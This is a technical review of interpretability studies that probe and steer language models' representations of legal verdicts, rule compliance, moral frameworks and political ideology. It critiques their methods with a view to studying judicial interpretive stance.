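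Copying activations from the tuned models into their base versions doesn't settle this, because copying at these layers carries over everything the activations contain, including any preparation to answer the question. The copying made the principles appear in the answers of Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but it mostly failed elsewhere. In Qwen, the patched base model named the targeted principles in 10 of 12 cases, while the tuned model named them in only 7.

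The probe results may again reflect vocabulary. Shuffling the scores cannot rule this out, as explained earlier, and the experiment did not compare the probes with a word-count classifier. The attention heads most closely related to the principles did attend mainly to tokens outside a list of obvious keywords (such as "speech" and "press" for free expression), which is some evidence against simple keyword matching. Comparing the probes with a word-count classifier would be a stronger test, because the classifier could also learn from words missing from the list, such as "school" or "segregated" for equal protection.

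Forty-nine cases is also a very small sample for activations with thousands of dimensions, and the models may well have memorised commentary on such famous cases.

Even if this result were flawless, it would be about the subject of a case, not a method of interpretation. A textualist and a purposivist can agree that a case is about free speech and still disagree about how to read the statute that restricts speech. Researchers could fairly easily adapt the design to study interpretive stance by replacing the famous cases with obscure ones and scoring reliance on text and purpose, without mentioning text or purpose in the prompt.

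### Watching a verdict form

A model's leaning towards a verdict is the main confound for interpretive stance, and researchers can measure it directly. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz did so in a five-day project for the ARENA training programme. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, a set of invented criminal cases with ambiguous evidence. After each sentence of the reasoning they inserted the string "VERDICT:" and compared the scores of the two possible next tokens:

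leaning = score("innocent") − score("guilty")

In one case, police found 47 grams of cocaine in the defendant's flat, above the 28 grams at which the law presumed intent to sell. The defendant said he had bought in bulk for his own use. The model's leaning jumped towards guilty after a sentence about the quantity and the paraphernalia, then returned to neutral after the next sentence, which gave his innocent explanations for the scale and the bags. In some cases, the leaning changed sign partway through the reasoning.

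They then trained probes to predict the leaning from unmodified activations. The best was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. On held-out cases, its output had the correct sign for up to 95% of sentences, compared with 85% for the best linear probe.

Several other probe designs scored only 23% to 33%, which JeaniceK and colleagues attribute to the probes always predicting one side. If so, always predicting the other side would have scored roughly 67% to 77%, which gives a baseline for the other results. The attention probe scored far above that baseline, but a linear probe trained on only the last third of each reasoning trace scored 72%, which is no better than the baseline.

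This work uses the right kind of text for studying interpretive stance, because the probe measures the model's own leaning as it reasons, which the trade-secret probes did not. But that leaning is towards an outcome rather than a stance. The probe also transferred poorly to other kinds of judgement, so even the outcome direction it found may be specific to criminal verdicts.

A verdict probe could still provide the outcome direction that a steering study of stance needs for comparison. The interruption method might also work for stance. A researcher could stop the model at several points in its reasoning, insert an unfinished sentence such as "The best guide to the meaning of this statute is its", and compare the model's scores for "text" and "purpose" as the next word. This would show how the model's emphasis shifts as it reasons, although the inserted sentence might prompt the model to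 think about method.

However, the invented cases would have to change. JeaniceK and colleagues also replaced individual sentences in a 70-billion-parameter model's reasoning and let it continue, to find which sentences most influenced the verdict. These were generally sentences that recalled facts, whereas earlier researchers had found that sentences about planning or reconsidering an earlier step mattered most in mathematical reasoning. The importance of facts makes sense in cases about whether a defendant meant to sell cocaine, where nobody disputes what the statute means. A model has little occasion to use an interpretive stance in such a case, so there would be little for a probe to detect.

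### Verdicts that barely depend on the rule

An interpretive stance can affect a verdict only if the rule's text affects it. Two studies of regulatory compliance suggest that assuming the text has an effect is less safe than it sounds. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) gave five models rules paired with cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, and asked whether each case complied. Then they deleted the rule, swapped it for one from another area, or changed its "must" to "must not".

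The four general-purpose models were right 90% to 92% of the time when given the correct rule. Deleting the rule changed only 5% to 8% of their verdicts. Swapping it changed 8% to 12%, and reversing its obligations changed 6% to 14%.

The obvious explanation is that most of the cases were easy. A company that kept customers' data for years without a reason has probably broken some rule, whatever the exact wording. But for each general-purpose model, deleting the rule turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 94 to 187 cases, and in those cases swapping the rule changed the verdict at least 73% of the time. Sadhu and colleagues take this as evidence that models follow the rule closely when they can't answer correctly without it. That may be right, but they selected these cases because the verdict had already changed once. In some of them, the model may have been undecided, and any change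 to the prompt would have changed the verdict.

Another problem is that the standard prompt cut each rule off after 300 characters, so it may sometimes have omitted the operative clause. The result also depends on the material. The same changes altered 32% of Llama-3.3-70B's verdicts on ContractNLI, a dataset of short claims about contracts, compared with 8% on the compliance cases.

The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction between the models' activations on compliant and violating cases, then measured how far changing the rule moved an activation along it. The average movement was 13% to 23% of the typical reading, depending on the model. They note that rule information could still lie along other directions, or at other layers or tokens.

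*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, a companion study by Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), found that a compliance direction separated compliant from violating cases with a mean AUC of 0.952 when the rule was present and 0.955 when it was absent. A direction fitted to tell positive film reviews from negative ones scored 0.914 on the same cases. Much of what looked like a representation of legal compliance may therefore be a representation of negative sentiment.

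One specialised model in the study, built to apply whatever policy it receives, correctly identified the governing clause 91% to 95% of the time. But when the researchers replaced that clause with its permissive counterpart, the model's verdict changed in only 7.1% of cases. A model can evidently cite a rule without basing its verdict on the rule's content, and a model that cites "plain meaning" might rely just as little on the text.

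The companion study's most useful contribution is a dataset on which wording can't help. Each of its 200 templates crosses two rules with two scenarios. An example of the structure:

| | Data kept for 400 days | Data deleted after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| "Delete data within 90 days" | Violation | Compliant |
| "Keep data for at least 90 days" | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule and each scenario appears once with each answer. A word-count classifier trained on the rule, the scenario or both scored an AUC of exactly 0.500.

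The design is also hard on linear probes. Suppose the rule and the scenario each add their own vector to the activation. Any linear probe's score is then a sum as well,

score = c + f(rule) + g(scenario)

and the scores along the two diagonals of the table have the same total:

score(delete, 400) + score(keep, 30) = score(delete, 30) + score(keep, 400)

A correct probe would need both scores on the left to be above its cut-off and both on the right to be below it, which is impossible. So a linear probe can succeed only if some layer of the model has already computed how the rule applies to the scenario.

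Compliance directions computed from other data scored 0.50 to 0.54 on these cases. The best probe trained on the crossed cases, a small neural network applied to Qwen3-8B, reached 0.670. One model scored 0.507 when limited to a single-token answer and 0.849 when allowed to reason step by step. The 0.849 figure comes from only 40 of the 200 templates, and reasoning gave the model far more computation, but the result shows that the task is solvable.

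A crossed design suits interpretive stance unusually well. A researcher could choose one case in which the statute's text favours the government and its purpose favours the defendant, and another in which these are reversed, then write a textualist and a purposivist opinion on each. The government would win in the textualist opinion on the first case and in the purposivist opinion on the second, so neither the case nor the winner alone would predict the stance. A probe could identify the stance only by relating the result to the statute, or by recognising the vocabulary of each method, which the researcher would still have to edit out.

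The gap between single-token answers and written reasoning may also indicate where to look for a model's interpretive stance. If small models combine a rule with the facts mainly while they write, the stance governing their reasoning might be detectable only on the reasoning tokens, and not at the end of the prompt, where the constitutional experiment took its measurements.

### Attempts to steer legal and moral judgements

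The constitutional experiment included a steering test on Gemma 2 27B. Adding the direction for a principle made that principle appear in 11 of 25 cases where the unsteered answer had not mentioned it, but lowered its rank in 4. Subtracting the direction removed the principle in 5 cases and made it more prominent in 7. These tests used a vector a tenth as long as the model's own activation. When the vector was at least half as long as the activation, the output became multilingual gibberish or a single repeated character.

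Reversing the steering direction therefore did not reverse the effect. In the answer on *Roe v. Wade*, for example, the model did not mention free expression without steering, but did mention it whether the experimenter added or subtracted the free expression direction. Any disturbance may have been enough to make the model list more principles, and without a comparison to random vectors, we can't tell how many of the 11 successes had that cause. The prompt also named all five principles, so a small amount of steering only had to change which ones the model mentioned. In the *Roe* answer, the model listed free expression last and called it not directly relevant, which is hardly a change in legal reasoning.

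In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu and colleagues steered two Llama models along the compliance direction to try to improve their accuracy, but no setting significantly beat the unsteered model. On the cases least sensitive to the rule, Llama-3.1-8B was right 92.8% of the time without steering and 92.3% to 92.5% with it. Llama-3.3-70B improved from 92.1% to 92.3%, a difference well within chance. Telling models to quote the relevant clause before answering didn't help either, and it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on those cases by 2.8 points.

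This null result is less informative than it seems. The direction runs from violation to compliance, so it represents the outcome. Steering along it should make the model call more cases compliant, which would correct some errors on compliant cases and create new ones on violations. Because most areas in the sample had equal numbers of each, accuracy would stay level or fall even if the direction controlled the verdict, unless the model had started out biased towards finding violations. Testing whether steering can make a model use the rule would require a vector for using the rule, perhaps built from cases where the model did and did not respond to a change in the rule. Counting how many verdicts moved each way would also have been more informative than measuring accuracy.

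A pilot study of moral judgements reports much stronger effects. Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 284 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "Lying to save lives is morally" and "Lying to save face is morally". They compared the scores of permissive next words, like "acceptable", with those of restrictive ones, like "wrong":

m = score(permissive) − score(restrictive)

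For each pair, they took the difference between the two sentences' activations at the last token and added it at ten layers. To decide what counted as a real effect, they applied the same steering to neutral sentences, such as ones about the weather, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the resulting changes in m. At the best steering strength, 20.1% of the pairs moved past the threshold in the expected direction. The neutral sentences' continuations did not change.

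The 20.1% success rate is probably an overestimate, because Liga and Yu chose the best strength on the same 284 pairs, as they acknowledge. That strength was 1.2, the largest they tried, but they had set the threshold using strengths of 1.0 or less. At 1.0, the success rate was only 3.5%.

The headline result concerns single neurons. Pushing just five neurons in each of two late layers moved m in the intended direction on every pair, and pushing them the other way reversed the effect. This sounds like a precise control for moral stance. But before counting successes, Liga and Yu tested each neuron and set the sign of its push so that m would rise. If a neuron changes m by g for each unit of push, the chosen sign s makes s·g positive, and a push of strength α changes m by approximately

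α·s·g = α|g|

This is positive for any neuron that affects m at all, and it becomes negative when α does. A neuron unrelated to morality would pass the same test if its effect were large enough. The threshold for neurons was also half that for whole layers. Liga and Yu do not compare these neurons with randomly picked ones given the same choice of sign, though they list tests with random directions among their next steps.

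Liga and Yu present their method as relevant to law, but "permissive" and "restrictive" are verdicts rather than interpretive philosophies. Their intervention also acts at the last token, immediately before the model outputs "acceptable" or "wrong". Yuan and Vlachos's logic experiment, described earlier, showed that a vector applied at that point can change the answer without affecting any reasoning. Liga and Yu's sentences include no reasoning before the answer, so their results could reflect either a change in moral view or a change in the probability of one word.

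Steering has had clearer success in changing how models read language outside the law. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) studies words like "some", which literally allows "all" but usually suggests "not all". The four models it tested rarely preferred the suggested (pragmatic) meaning by default, and steering made them prefer it much more often. Because steering changed an interpretation rather than a verdict, this result is a closer analogue to interpretive stance than most of the legal experiments are. The analogy is limited, however, because textualists and purposivists both want the meaning an ordinary reader would take from "some", and their disagreement begins after that.

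### Correct verdicts with strange ingredients

The remaining legal study analyses a model's output rather than its activations. In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined which phrases in a case description affect the model's verdict, and whether a lawyer would think they should. They tested two general-purpose and two law-specific models on English and Chinese cases, 100 from each dataset. Two senior lawyers picked ten informative phrases in each case, and a group of 16 legal experts and volunteers marked each phrase as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden (meaning it could mislead the model).

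The researchers then hid the phrases in every combination, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of each case, and recorded the model's score for the verdict each time. From these scores they calculated how much each phrase contributed by itself and how much came from phrases in combination. For two phrases, the joint effect is

interaction = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

where v is the score. If the score is 0 with neither phrase, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both, the interaction is 1, the part that neither phrase explains by itself. Chen and colleagues call an interaction of this kind reliable if it includes at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones.

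In one case that Chen and colleagues studied, Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, causing a slight injury. Bob then hit Charlie with a shovel and killed him. SaulLM-7B, a model trained on legal text, gave the correct verdict of assault for Andy. But "with a shovel" raised the score for that verdict by 0.93 and "death" lowered it by 1.04, although both describe what Bob did. Only 41.5% of the total interaction strength was reliable. Across the datasets, over half of the interactions behind the models' verdicts were unreliable.

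The finding is a useful warning against inferring sound reasoning from correct answers, but the figure depends on a debatable definition of which interactions are unreliable. To judge Andy correctly, a model has to work out that Bob caused Charlie's death. It might do so through an interaction between "death" and "with a shovel", which the definition would count as unreliable because it contains forbidden phrases. The measure therefore can't distinguish a model that confuses the two defendants from one that uses Bob's conduct to tell them apart.

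Chen and colleagues prove that their interactions reproduce the model's score on all 1,024 versions of a case. But their formula has at least as many adjustable numbers as scores to match, so it could reproduce any set of scores, including random ones. Their finding that a fairly small number of interactions account for most of the model's score is more informative, but it still describes how the output depends on the input, and the model's internal computation could be organised quite differently.

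In another of their examples, two men rob Andy at knifepoint. SaulLM-7B's verdict on the men was robbery when the description called Andy a judge, but "not mentioned" when it called him a volunteer. This change is harder to justify, because a victim's occupation has no bearing on whether a robbery took place. Yet more than 80% of the interaction strength in this case was reliable, about twice the share in the assault case. So a high overall share of reliable interaction strength doesn't guarantee that an irrelevant detail won't change the verdict.

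Hiding phrases in a prompt could help identify a model's interpretive stance, because it measures what the model relies on without trusting its stated reasons. Suppose a prompt contains § 1519, the facts of *Yates* and a paragraph about Enron and the aims of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A researcher could hide the word "any", the section's heading and the Enron paragraph in every combination. If the model decides as a textualist, hiding the statutory words should change the verdict more than hiding the paragraph does, and the reverse should hold for a purposivist. Repeating this over many statutes would give each case a score for how much the model relied on text and how much on purpose.

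Those scores could then serve as labels for a probe. Unlike a lawyer's label on someone else's opinion or an instruction in the prompt, they would describe the stance the model adopted in each case. Hiding a phrase can leave a text that no court would see, so researchers would need to check the scores against complete, rewritten versions of at least some of the cases.

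## Internal directions for rule-based and consequence-based moral reasoning

Most of the experiments on legal material tested for facts, topics or verdicts. Research on moral reasoning has tested for something closer to an interpretive philosophy, a view about which reasons count. Deontologists judge an act by whether it conforms to a duty or rule, and utilitarians by how it affects everyone's welfare. They can agree that an act is wrong but disagree about why, just as a textualist and a purposivist can both vote to affirm for different reasons. If models encode a style of moral reasoning separately from its conclusion, they might also encode legal method separately from the verdict.

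### One act, two questions

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) tested this with a two-by-two design. Shi took everyday scenarios from three collections of moral judgements and wrote two versions of the question about them. The rule version reads "Given the social rule that [norm], is this action acceptable?" The consequence version replaces the social rule with the outcomes for those involved. In each version, the correct answer was "acceptable" for half the examples and "unacceptable" for the rest, which gave 180 training examples for each combination of version and answer. Shi then trained two linear probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt, one to predict the version of the question and one to predict the correct answer.

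In three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the style probe's readings correlated with style at 0.87 to 0.98 and with the verdict at less than 0.03. The verdict probe showed the reverse pattern, and the two probes' readings correlated with each other at less than 0.04. Shi calls the directions orthogonal and concludes that the models do not place style and verdict on a single scale of strictness.

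That conclusion holds, since a linear probe could not recover two independent labels from one number. But the low correlation comes partly from the design. Style and verdict are uncorrelated in the data, so any two probes that track them accurately will have nearly uncorrelated outputs, even if the model's own vectors for style and verdict overlap. Suppose a change of style adds m = (1, 0) to the activation and a change of verdict adds p = (1, 1), at 45 degrees to m. A probe with weights (1, −1) responds only to style, because its dot product is 1 with m and 0 with p. A probe with weights (0, 1) responds only to the verdict.

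Wording is a bigger problem. The two kinds of question use different stock phrases, so Shi also wrote 32 new questions, half of them on legal subjects, that avoid the phrasing of the training data. These are the shares of questions whose style each method identified:

| Method | Original phrasing | New phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 100% | 59.4% |
| Single words | 100% | 50.0% |
| Word pairs | 100% | 43.8% |
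| Hand-written keyword list | 87.9% | 75.0% |

The probe answered 19 of 32 questions correctly (59.4%), three more than the single-word classifier. Random guessing would get at least 19 right about 19% of the time. A simple list of keywords also scored higher than the probe. Shi reports a 15.6-point advantage over the stronger word-based classifier, but that is the gap to the weaker one. The gap to the stronger is 9.4 points.

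A transfer test supports the same conclusion. Shi trained the style probe on all but one source of scenarios and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy was 90% to 100% for three sources and 51.7% for the fourth, in which both kinds of question begin with the same words.

The verdict probe's accuracy looks suspiciously high too. It predicted the correct answer to every test question, although Qwen2.5-7B itself gave that answer only 61.3% of the time. A perfect score is surprising even though activations can hold information that a model's answers don't reflect. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) reports 84% to 95% accuracy for probes of a model ten times as large on ETHICS, one of the collections that Shi used. The tasks differ somewhat, but the verdicts in Shi's data may also have come with a surface cue. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan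 found such a problem in their own probes, whose predictions changed considerably when the scenarios were paraphrased. Steering along the probes' directions also changed whether a model chose option A or B without making its moral judgements more accurate.

### A style direction that moves the verdict

Shi next steered Qwen2.5-7B with the style probe's weight vector, scaled to about 14% of the activation's usual length, and measured

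lean = log(P(acceptable) / P(unacceptable))

where each P adds up the probabilities of a few matching words, including "yes" and "no". On rule-framed questions, a push in one direction raised the lean by 2.03 when the correct answer was "acceptable" and by 2.88 when it was not. On consequence-framed questions, the opposite push lowered it by 0.64 and 1.38. Cohen's d divides the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts, so the first figure, with a standard deviation of 1.97, gives d = 1.03. In three of the four groups d was above 1.0 in size. Two random vectors had less than half the effect. Few answers changed, however, and overall accuracy rose only from 61.3% to 65.0%.

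These effects are substantial, but they are on the verdict, which the style direction was supposed to be separate from. On rule-framed questions whose correct answer was "acceptable", the style direction moved the verdict nearly twice as far as the verdict direction did (2.03 against 1.11). The steering tests did not measure whether the model's reasons became more rule-based.

The invented probes above show how this could happen. Adding the style probe's weights, (1, −1), to an activation changes the verdict probe's reading by −1, even though the style probe ignores the verdict. More generally, a vector that measures one property independently of another can still change the other when a researcher adds it to an activation. Researchers steering interpretive stance therefore have a reason to use a balanced difference in means, or at least to measure what else their vector changes.

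Shi argues that the style vector does more than push the model towards acceptance, based on ten pairs of questions in which the rule and the consequences support opposite answers. In one, a doctor with a single dose of a drug must choose between a 70-year-old who was first on the waiting list and a 10-year-old with decades to live. Steering raised accuracy on the rule-framed questions from 40% to 70%, a difference of three answers. It changed no answers to the consequence-framed questions, although it shifted the model's lean on them by a comparable amount, 2.61. But a uniform push towards acceptance could produce the same pattern, because it would change an answer only where the model had leaned slightly towards "unacceptable", and Shi notes that the model was very confident about the consequence-framed questions.

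The article is also unclear about what the direction represents. One passage describes a positive push as a move towards consequences, while another explains the effect of the same push by the model's association of rules with permission. In one table, the push raises the lean on a group of rule-framed questions by 2.03, but in another it lowers that lean by 1.08 at the same layer and strength.

Two further results bear on whether the model uses the direction when it reasons. Removing both directions from the activations had almost no selective effect on verdicts. Shi attributes this to redundancy, with the model encoding the same information elsewhere, but the same result would appear if the model made little use of the directions. When the prompts were neutral, the style reading did not predict whether the model would reason from rules or from consequences (r = −0.056, p = 0.79). This is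 the study's closest test of adopted stance, but the p-value implies only about 25 prompts, so the test could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

Shi's interpretation is suitably modest. Activations that separate the two conditions show that the model distinguishes two ways of posing a question, not that it holds a moral theory.

### Encoded before tuning, used after it

Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Decoded but Unused*, studied the gap between encoding a framing and using it. They took 100 dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, wrote a sympathetic and a condemning account of each, and asked both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B whether the actions were justified.

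A linear probe distinguished the two framings with 92.0% accuracy in the pretrained model and 96.5% in the instruction-tuned model. But the sympathetic account raised the score for "Yes" relative to "No" by an average of 12.18 in the tuned model and only 0.04 in the pretrained model.

To see what had changed, Konrad and colleagues compared two directions at each layer:

f = mean(h, sympathetic) − mean(h, condemning)

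j = u_Yes − u_No

The alignment cosine is the cosine between the framing direction, f, and the judgement direction, j, which is built from the vectors that the model uses to score the two answers. At layer 25, it was 0.31 in the tuned model and 0.04 in the pretrained one. For comparison, the cosine of two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.02.

An alignment cosine is only a correlation between directions, so they also used activation patching. The researcher runs the model on one version of a dilemma and saves the activation at a chosen layer and token. The researcher then runs the model on the other version, overwrites the activation at the same place with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers finish. The result is

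recovery = (patched − original) / (donor − original)

where each term is the "Yes" score minus the "No" score. If the sympathetic version scores 0, the condemning version −12, and the sympathetic run −10.6 after receiving the condemning activation, the recovery is about 0.88. That is close to what Konrad and colleagues found at layer 20. Patching the other way recovered 0.52, perhaps because the model tends to condemn by default.

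Because patching copies everything in the activation, the researchers also ran a narrower test. At layers 20 and 25, they deleted four dimensions that captured the framing, after removing any overlap with the judgement direction. This still removed 82% of the framing's effect, far more than deleting random dimensions did. Much of the framing's influence evidently lies outside the judgement direction at those layers, and later layers turn it into an answer. A low alignment cosine is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use a representation.

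The pretrained model may also have failed to respond because, as with the base models in the constitutional-principles experiment, it was not answering the question. Checking whether its "Yes" and "No" scores respond to easy factual questions would help test this. Still, other studies also find that the representations themselves form early. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 base and tuned models and found that directions for moral concerns such as care and loyalty emerge in pretraining, and that later training selectively changes them.

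*Decoded but Unused* uses sympathetic and condemning framings, which resemble defence and prosecution briefs more than two methods of reading a statute. Its alignment cosine may therefore not suit a study of interpretive stance. Textualism favours the government in some cases and the defendant in others, so a stance direction could have a cosine near zero with "affirm" minus "reverse" and still matter a great deal.

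Patching is more promising, provided that the two cases differ. Suppose the model has reasoned as a textualist in a case where the legal text favours the government. A researcher copies the activation, or the part thought to encode interpretive stance, into a run where the model is reasoning as a purposivist and the text favours the defendant. The second verdict should shift towards the government if the patch carries the first verdict, and towards the defendant if it carries the textualist method.

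### Different directions with the same effect

Even if two philosophies have different directions, steering with either might have the same effect. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports this for six moral systems, including deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, in 13 open-weight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each system had a distinct direction within a small shared subspace that tracked endorsement. Steering with one system's direction could substitute for steering with another's, though not equally well for every target. Steering changed how strongly a model endorsed something about as often as it changed which framework the model emphasised.

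Both findings can be true. Suppose the utilitarian direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the deontological direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is only 0.36, so a probe could easily distinguish them. But if later layers read only the first component, and use it to set how strongly the model approves of an act, adding either vector has the same effect.

*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism. It derived each vector by comparing activations under an instruction that defined the framework with activations under a neutral instruction. This method could cause part of the overlap. If being given any framework adds i to the activation, Kantian deontology adds k, and act utilitarianism adds u, then the vectors are i + k and i + u. The shared i, which is unrelated to either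 philosophy, could dominate the vectors' effect on the model's answers. Subtracting one vector from the other removes i and leaves k − u.

Base models also show evidence of a shared component. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe to distinguish each of six moral concerns from neutral sentences. The six directions had an average pairwise cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. If every direction contained the same shared part and the remainders were perpendicular to one another, that part would account for 26% of each direction's squared length. It may represent morality in general or, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, just emotionally charged content.

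Vectors for textualism and purposivism could likewise share a component for statutory interpretation in general, so steering with either might just make the model discuss statutes more. A study of interpretive stance should therefore show that the two vectors, added separately, shift the model's reasoning in opposite directions.

### Setting the mixture

In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) tried to gain finer, adjustable control over how utilitarian or deontological a model is. In three older chat models of 6 to 7 billion parameters, they looked for layers where the same attention heads served both frameworks but fed into different perceptron units for each. Blocking the path to one framework's units pushed the model towards the other framework. In Llama-2-7B, 62% of answers were utilitarian without intervention, 84% with the deontological path blocked and 20% with the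 utilitarian path blocked.

They then used activations from the blocked models to find a utilitarian direction u and a deontological direction d. With a = d − u, the dial sets

h′ = h + [(1/k)·log(α_D/α_U) − a·h]·a/‖a‖²

where α_U and α_D are the desired weights, which add up to 1, and k is a scaling constant. The bracket is the gap between the target reading and the present one. After the update, a·h′ equals (1/k)·log(α_D/α_U) exactly, so equal weights give a reading of zero whatever the model was inclined to do before. With ordinary steering, the final reading depends on where it started.

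At all eleven settings from 0% to 100%, Llama's average utilitarian share came within 5 percentage points of the target. Stating the weights in the prompt made the share change more abruptly between low and high, and a target of 40% produced a share of about 10%.

It is less clear what the dial controls. The model gave a verdict, then a one-sentence reason beginning "From a [framework] perspective", and the score was the relative probability of "utilitarianism" and "deontology" after "From a". Yuan and colleagues had also chosen the perceptron units by how well their weights matched the model's output vectors for those two words, so the method could succeed just by making one word more likely. The model writes its verdict before it names a framework, and the main measure does not capture whether the verdict changed.

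Human readers judged that the justification fitted the named framework in 81% of Llama's sampled answers and 85% of those from Vicuna, another of the models. These figures suggest that the answers were coherent, but a model that has just written "From a utilitarian perspective" will probably continue with a utilitarian reason, whatever led it to write that word. A supplementary test gives better evidence that the directions capture more than the names of the two frameworks. Llama had to choose between a principle of never violating rights and one of maximising welfare, labelled A and B, and the prompt named neither framework. The share of welfare answers again closely followed the strength of the steering. However, the test repeated one abstract question and kept the letters in the same order.

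A percentage also means something different here than it would for a judge. At a setting of 60%, the model names utilitarianism in about 60% of its answers. A judge who gives the text 60% of the weight considers text and purpose together in every case, rather than deciding 60% of cases as a textualist. The result depends on how strong each consideration is in that case.

### How far the comparison with law holds

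Both contrasts concern which reasons count, and in both, people can agree on a conclusion but disagree about method, so the experimental designs carry over well. The contrasts are also somewhat similar in substance. A strict textualist and a rule-minded moralist would both object to the visitor who breaks John's house rule by wearing brand-new shoes, even though they don't dirty the floor.

But a statute's purpose differs from the consequences of applying it. The legislature's goal may be far from what would do the most good, and a faithful purposivist will sometimes advance a goal that turns out badly. Textualists can also care about consequences, and a common defence of textualism is that it makes the law more predictable.

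The rule-framed moral questions also state a rule whose meaning nobody disputes, whereas textualists and purposivists disagree about what a rule requires. Shi's contrast is closer to the one between formalism and pragmatism. Even a flawless result would not show whether the model distinguishes two ways of reading the same rule.

Legal method also settles questions about sources and authority, such as whether a committee report is evidence of meaning, when a canon applies, and what a judge should do about an earlier decision that the judge thinks is mistaken. Someone deciding whether to break a promise faces no such questions, so experiments on promises cannot test whether a model represents these parts of an interpretive philosophy.

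The hardest difference to account for is that judges can apply a method whose result they dislike. In the moral experiments, reasoning within a framework and approving of its answer usually go together, and the 13-model study found its directions in a subspace for endorsement. In *Yates*, Kagan thought § 1519 was a bad law but would still have upheld the conviction under it. A researcher could test whether a model separates applying a law from approving of it by giving it the facts of *Yates* and asking whether the statute covers a fish and whether Congress should have written it so broadly. Steering towards textualism should affect the first answer but not the second. A vector that also made the model approve of the statute would represent something closer to a moral outlook than to a method of interpretation.

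## Telling interpretive method apart from political ideology

American judges' interpretive methods correlate with their politics, so a probe trained to detect textualism could detect conservatism instead. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Gorsuch upheld civil rights for LGBTQ Americans* describes textualism as "traditionally popular on the right", and all three justices Donald Trump appointed in his first term were avowed textualists. A sample of recent textualist opinions will therefore include many written by conservatives, and probably many with conservative results.

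Political ideology is harder to rule out as an alternative explanation than vocabulary or a single judge's writing style. Liberal and conservative judges disagree about unions, pollution and policing, so a probe that detected only their politics might still transfer from one area of law to another.

### Political directions inside models

The evidence that models represent politics along a direction is much better than any evidence that they represent interpretive stance that way. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) used DW-NOMINATE scores, which political scientists calculate from lawmakers' votes on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They asked three 7-billion-parameter chat models to generate a statement by each of 552 politicians, nearly all of them members of the 2019–2021 Congress. The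 prompt contained the politician's name and little else. They then trained a separate linear probe on each attention head to predict the politician's score.

For politicians not in the training half, the best head in each model produced a rank correlation of about 0.85 (1 means the predicted and true orders match exactly). Shuffled scores gave about 0.15, and more flexible probes did no better than linear ones.

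A probe could achieve much of this correlation by identifying only each politician's party. Suppose the two parties are equal in size and do not overlap on the scale. A probe that separated them perfectly but ordered the members of each party at random would have a rank correlation of 0.75, and one that gave all members of a party the same score would reach 0.87. The correlations therefore do not show how well the probes distinguish a moderate from a radical in the same party. A textualism probe could similarly get most of its accuracy from the party of the president who appointed the judge.

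The probes learned something more general than a list of politicians. Without retraining, they predicted the political slant of 400 news outlets with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. Kim and colleagues also had the models write short statements on nine issues while steering them along the probes' weights. Steering strength correlated with the statements' political slant at 0.61 for Llama-2 and just under 0.4 for the other two models. Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion, and less well on free speech and trust in science.

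Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. A probe on layer 18 separated Republican from Democratic tweets with a cross-validated AUC of 0.935. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time. Some tweets give no clue to the author's party, such as Senator Rand Paul's annual "Happy Festivus".

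Tam then pushed the model along this direction as it completed 150 political prompts. The model described Medicare for All as "more equitable and effective" when pushed left and as "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right, attributing the second phrase to a real Republican congressman. Tam could not find a source for quotations of this kind.

The results are less clear-cut in the one displayed example about courts. When pushed to the right, the model called packing the Supreme Court "a power grab by Trump" but went on to defend a 13-member Court as constitutional. When pushed to the left, it attributed a condemnation of court packing to Barack Obama. A direction that works well on health policy may have unexpected effects on legal topics, and a study of interpretive stance should not rely on tweets alone to define ideology.

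### Thirty-two models and fifteen justices

Votes in court provide a more direct measure of judicial politics. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, gave models descriptions of 1,749 Supreme Court cases from 2006 to 2026 and told them to answer as a justice would, by naming a side. They combined these answers with the real justices' votes, which were available for 1,444 of the cases, and fitted a model in which the chance that judge i votes for a given side in case j rises with

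β_j·θ_i − α_j

Here θ_i is the judge's position on a single scale, α_j sets how little general support that side has, and β_j measures how sharply the case divides the two ends of the scale. A unanimous case has a β near zero, so it provides almost no information about any judge's position. Scalia's position anchors the conservative end of the scale, and Ginsburg's anchors the liberal end.

The published scale shows 15 justices and 32 models. Every model is to the left of Roberts and Kennedy, and a few small ones are to the left of Ketanji Brown Jackson, one of the Court's liberals. Most models still agreed with Democratic and Republican appointees at similar rates, partly because many of the Court's decisions are unanimous or nearly so.

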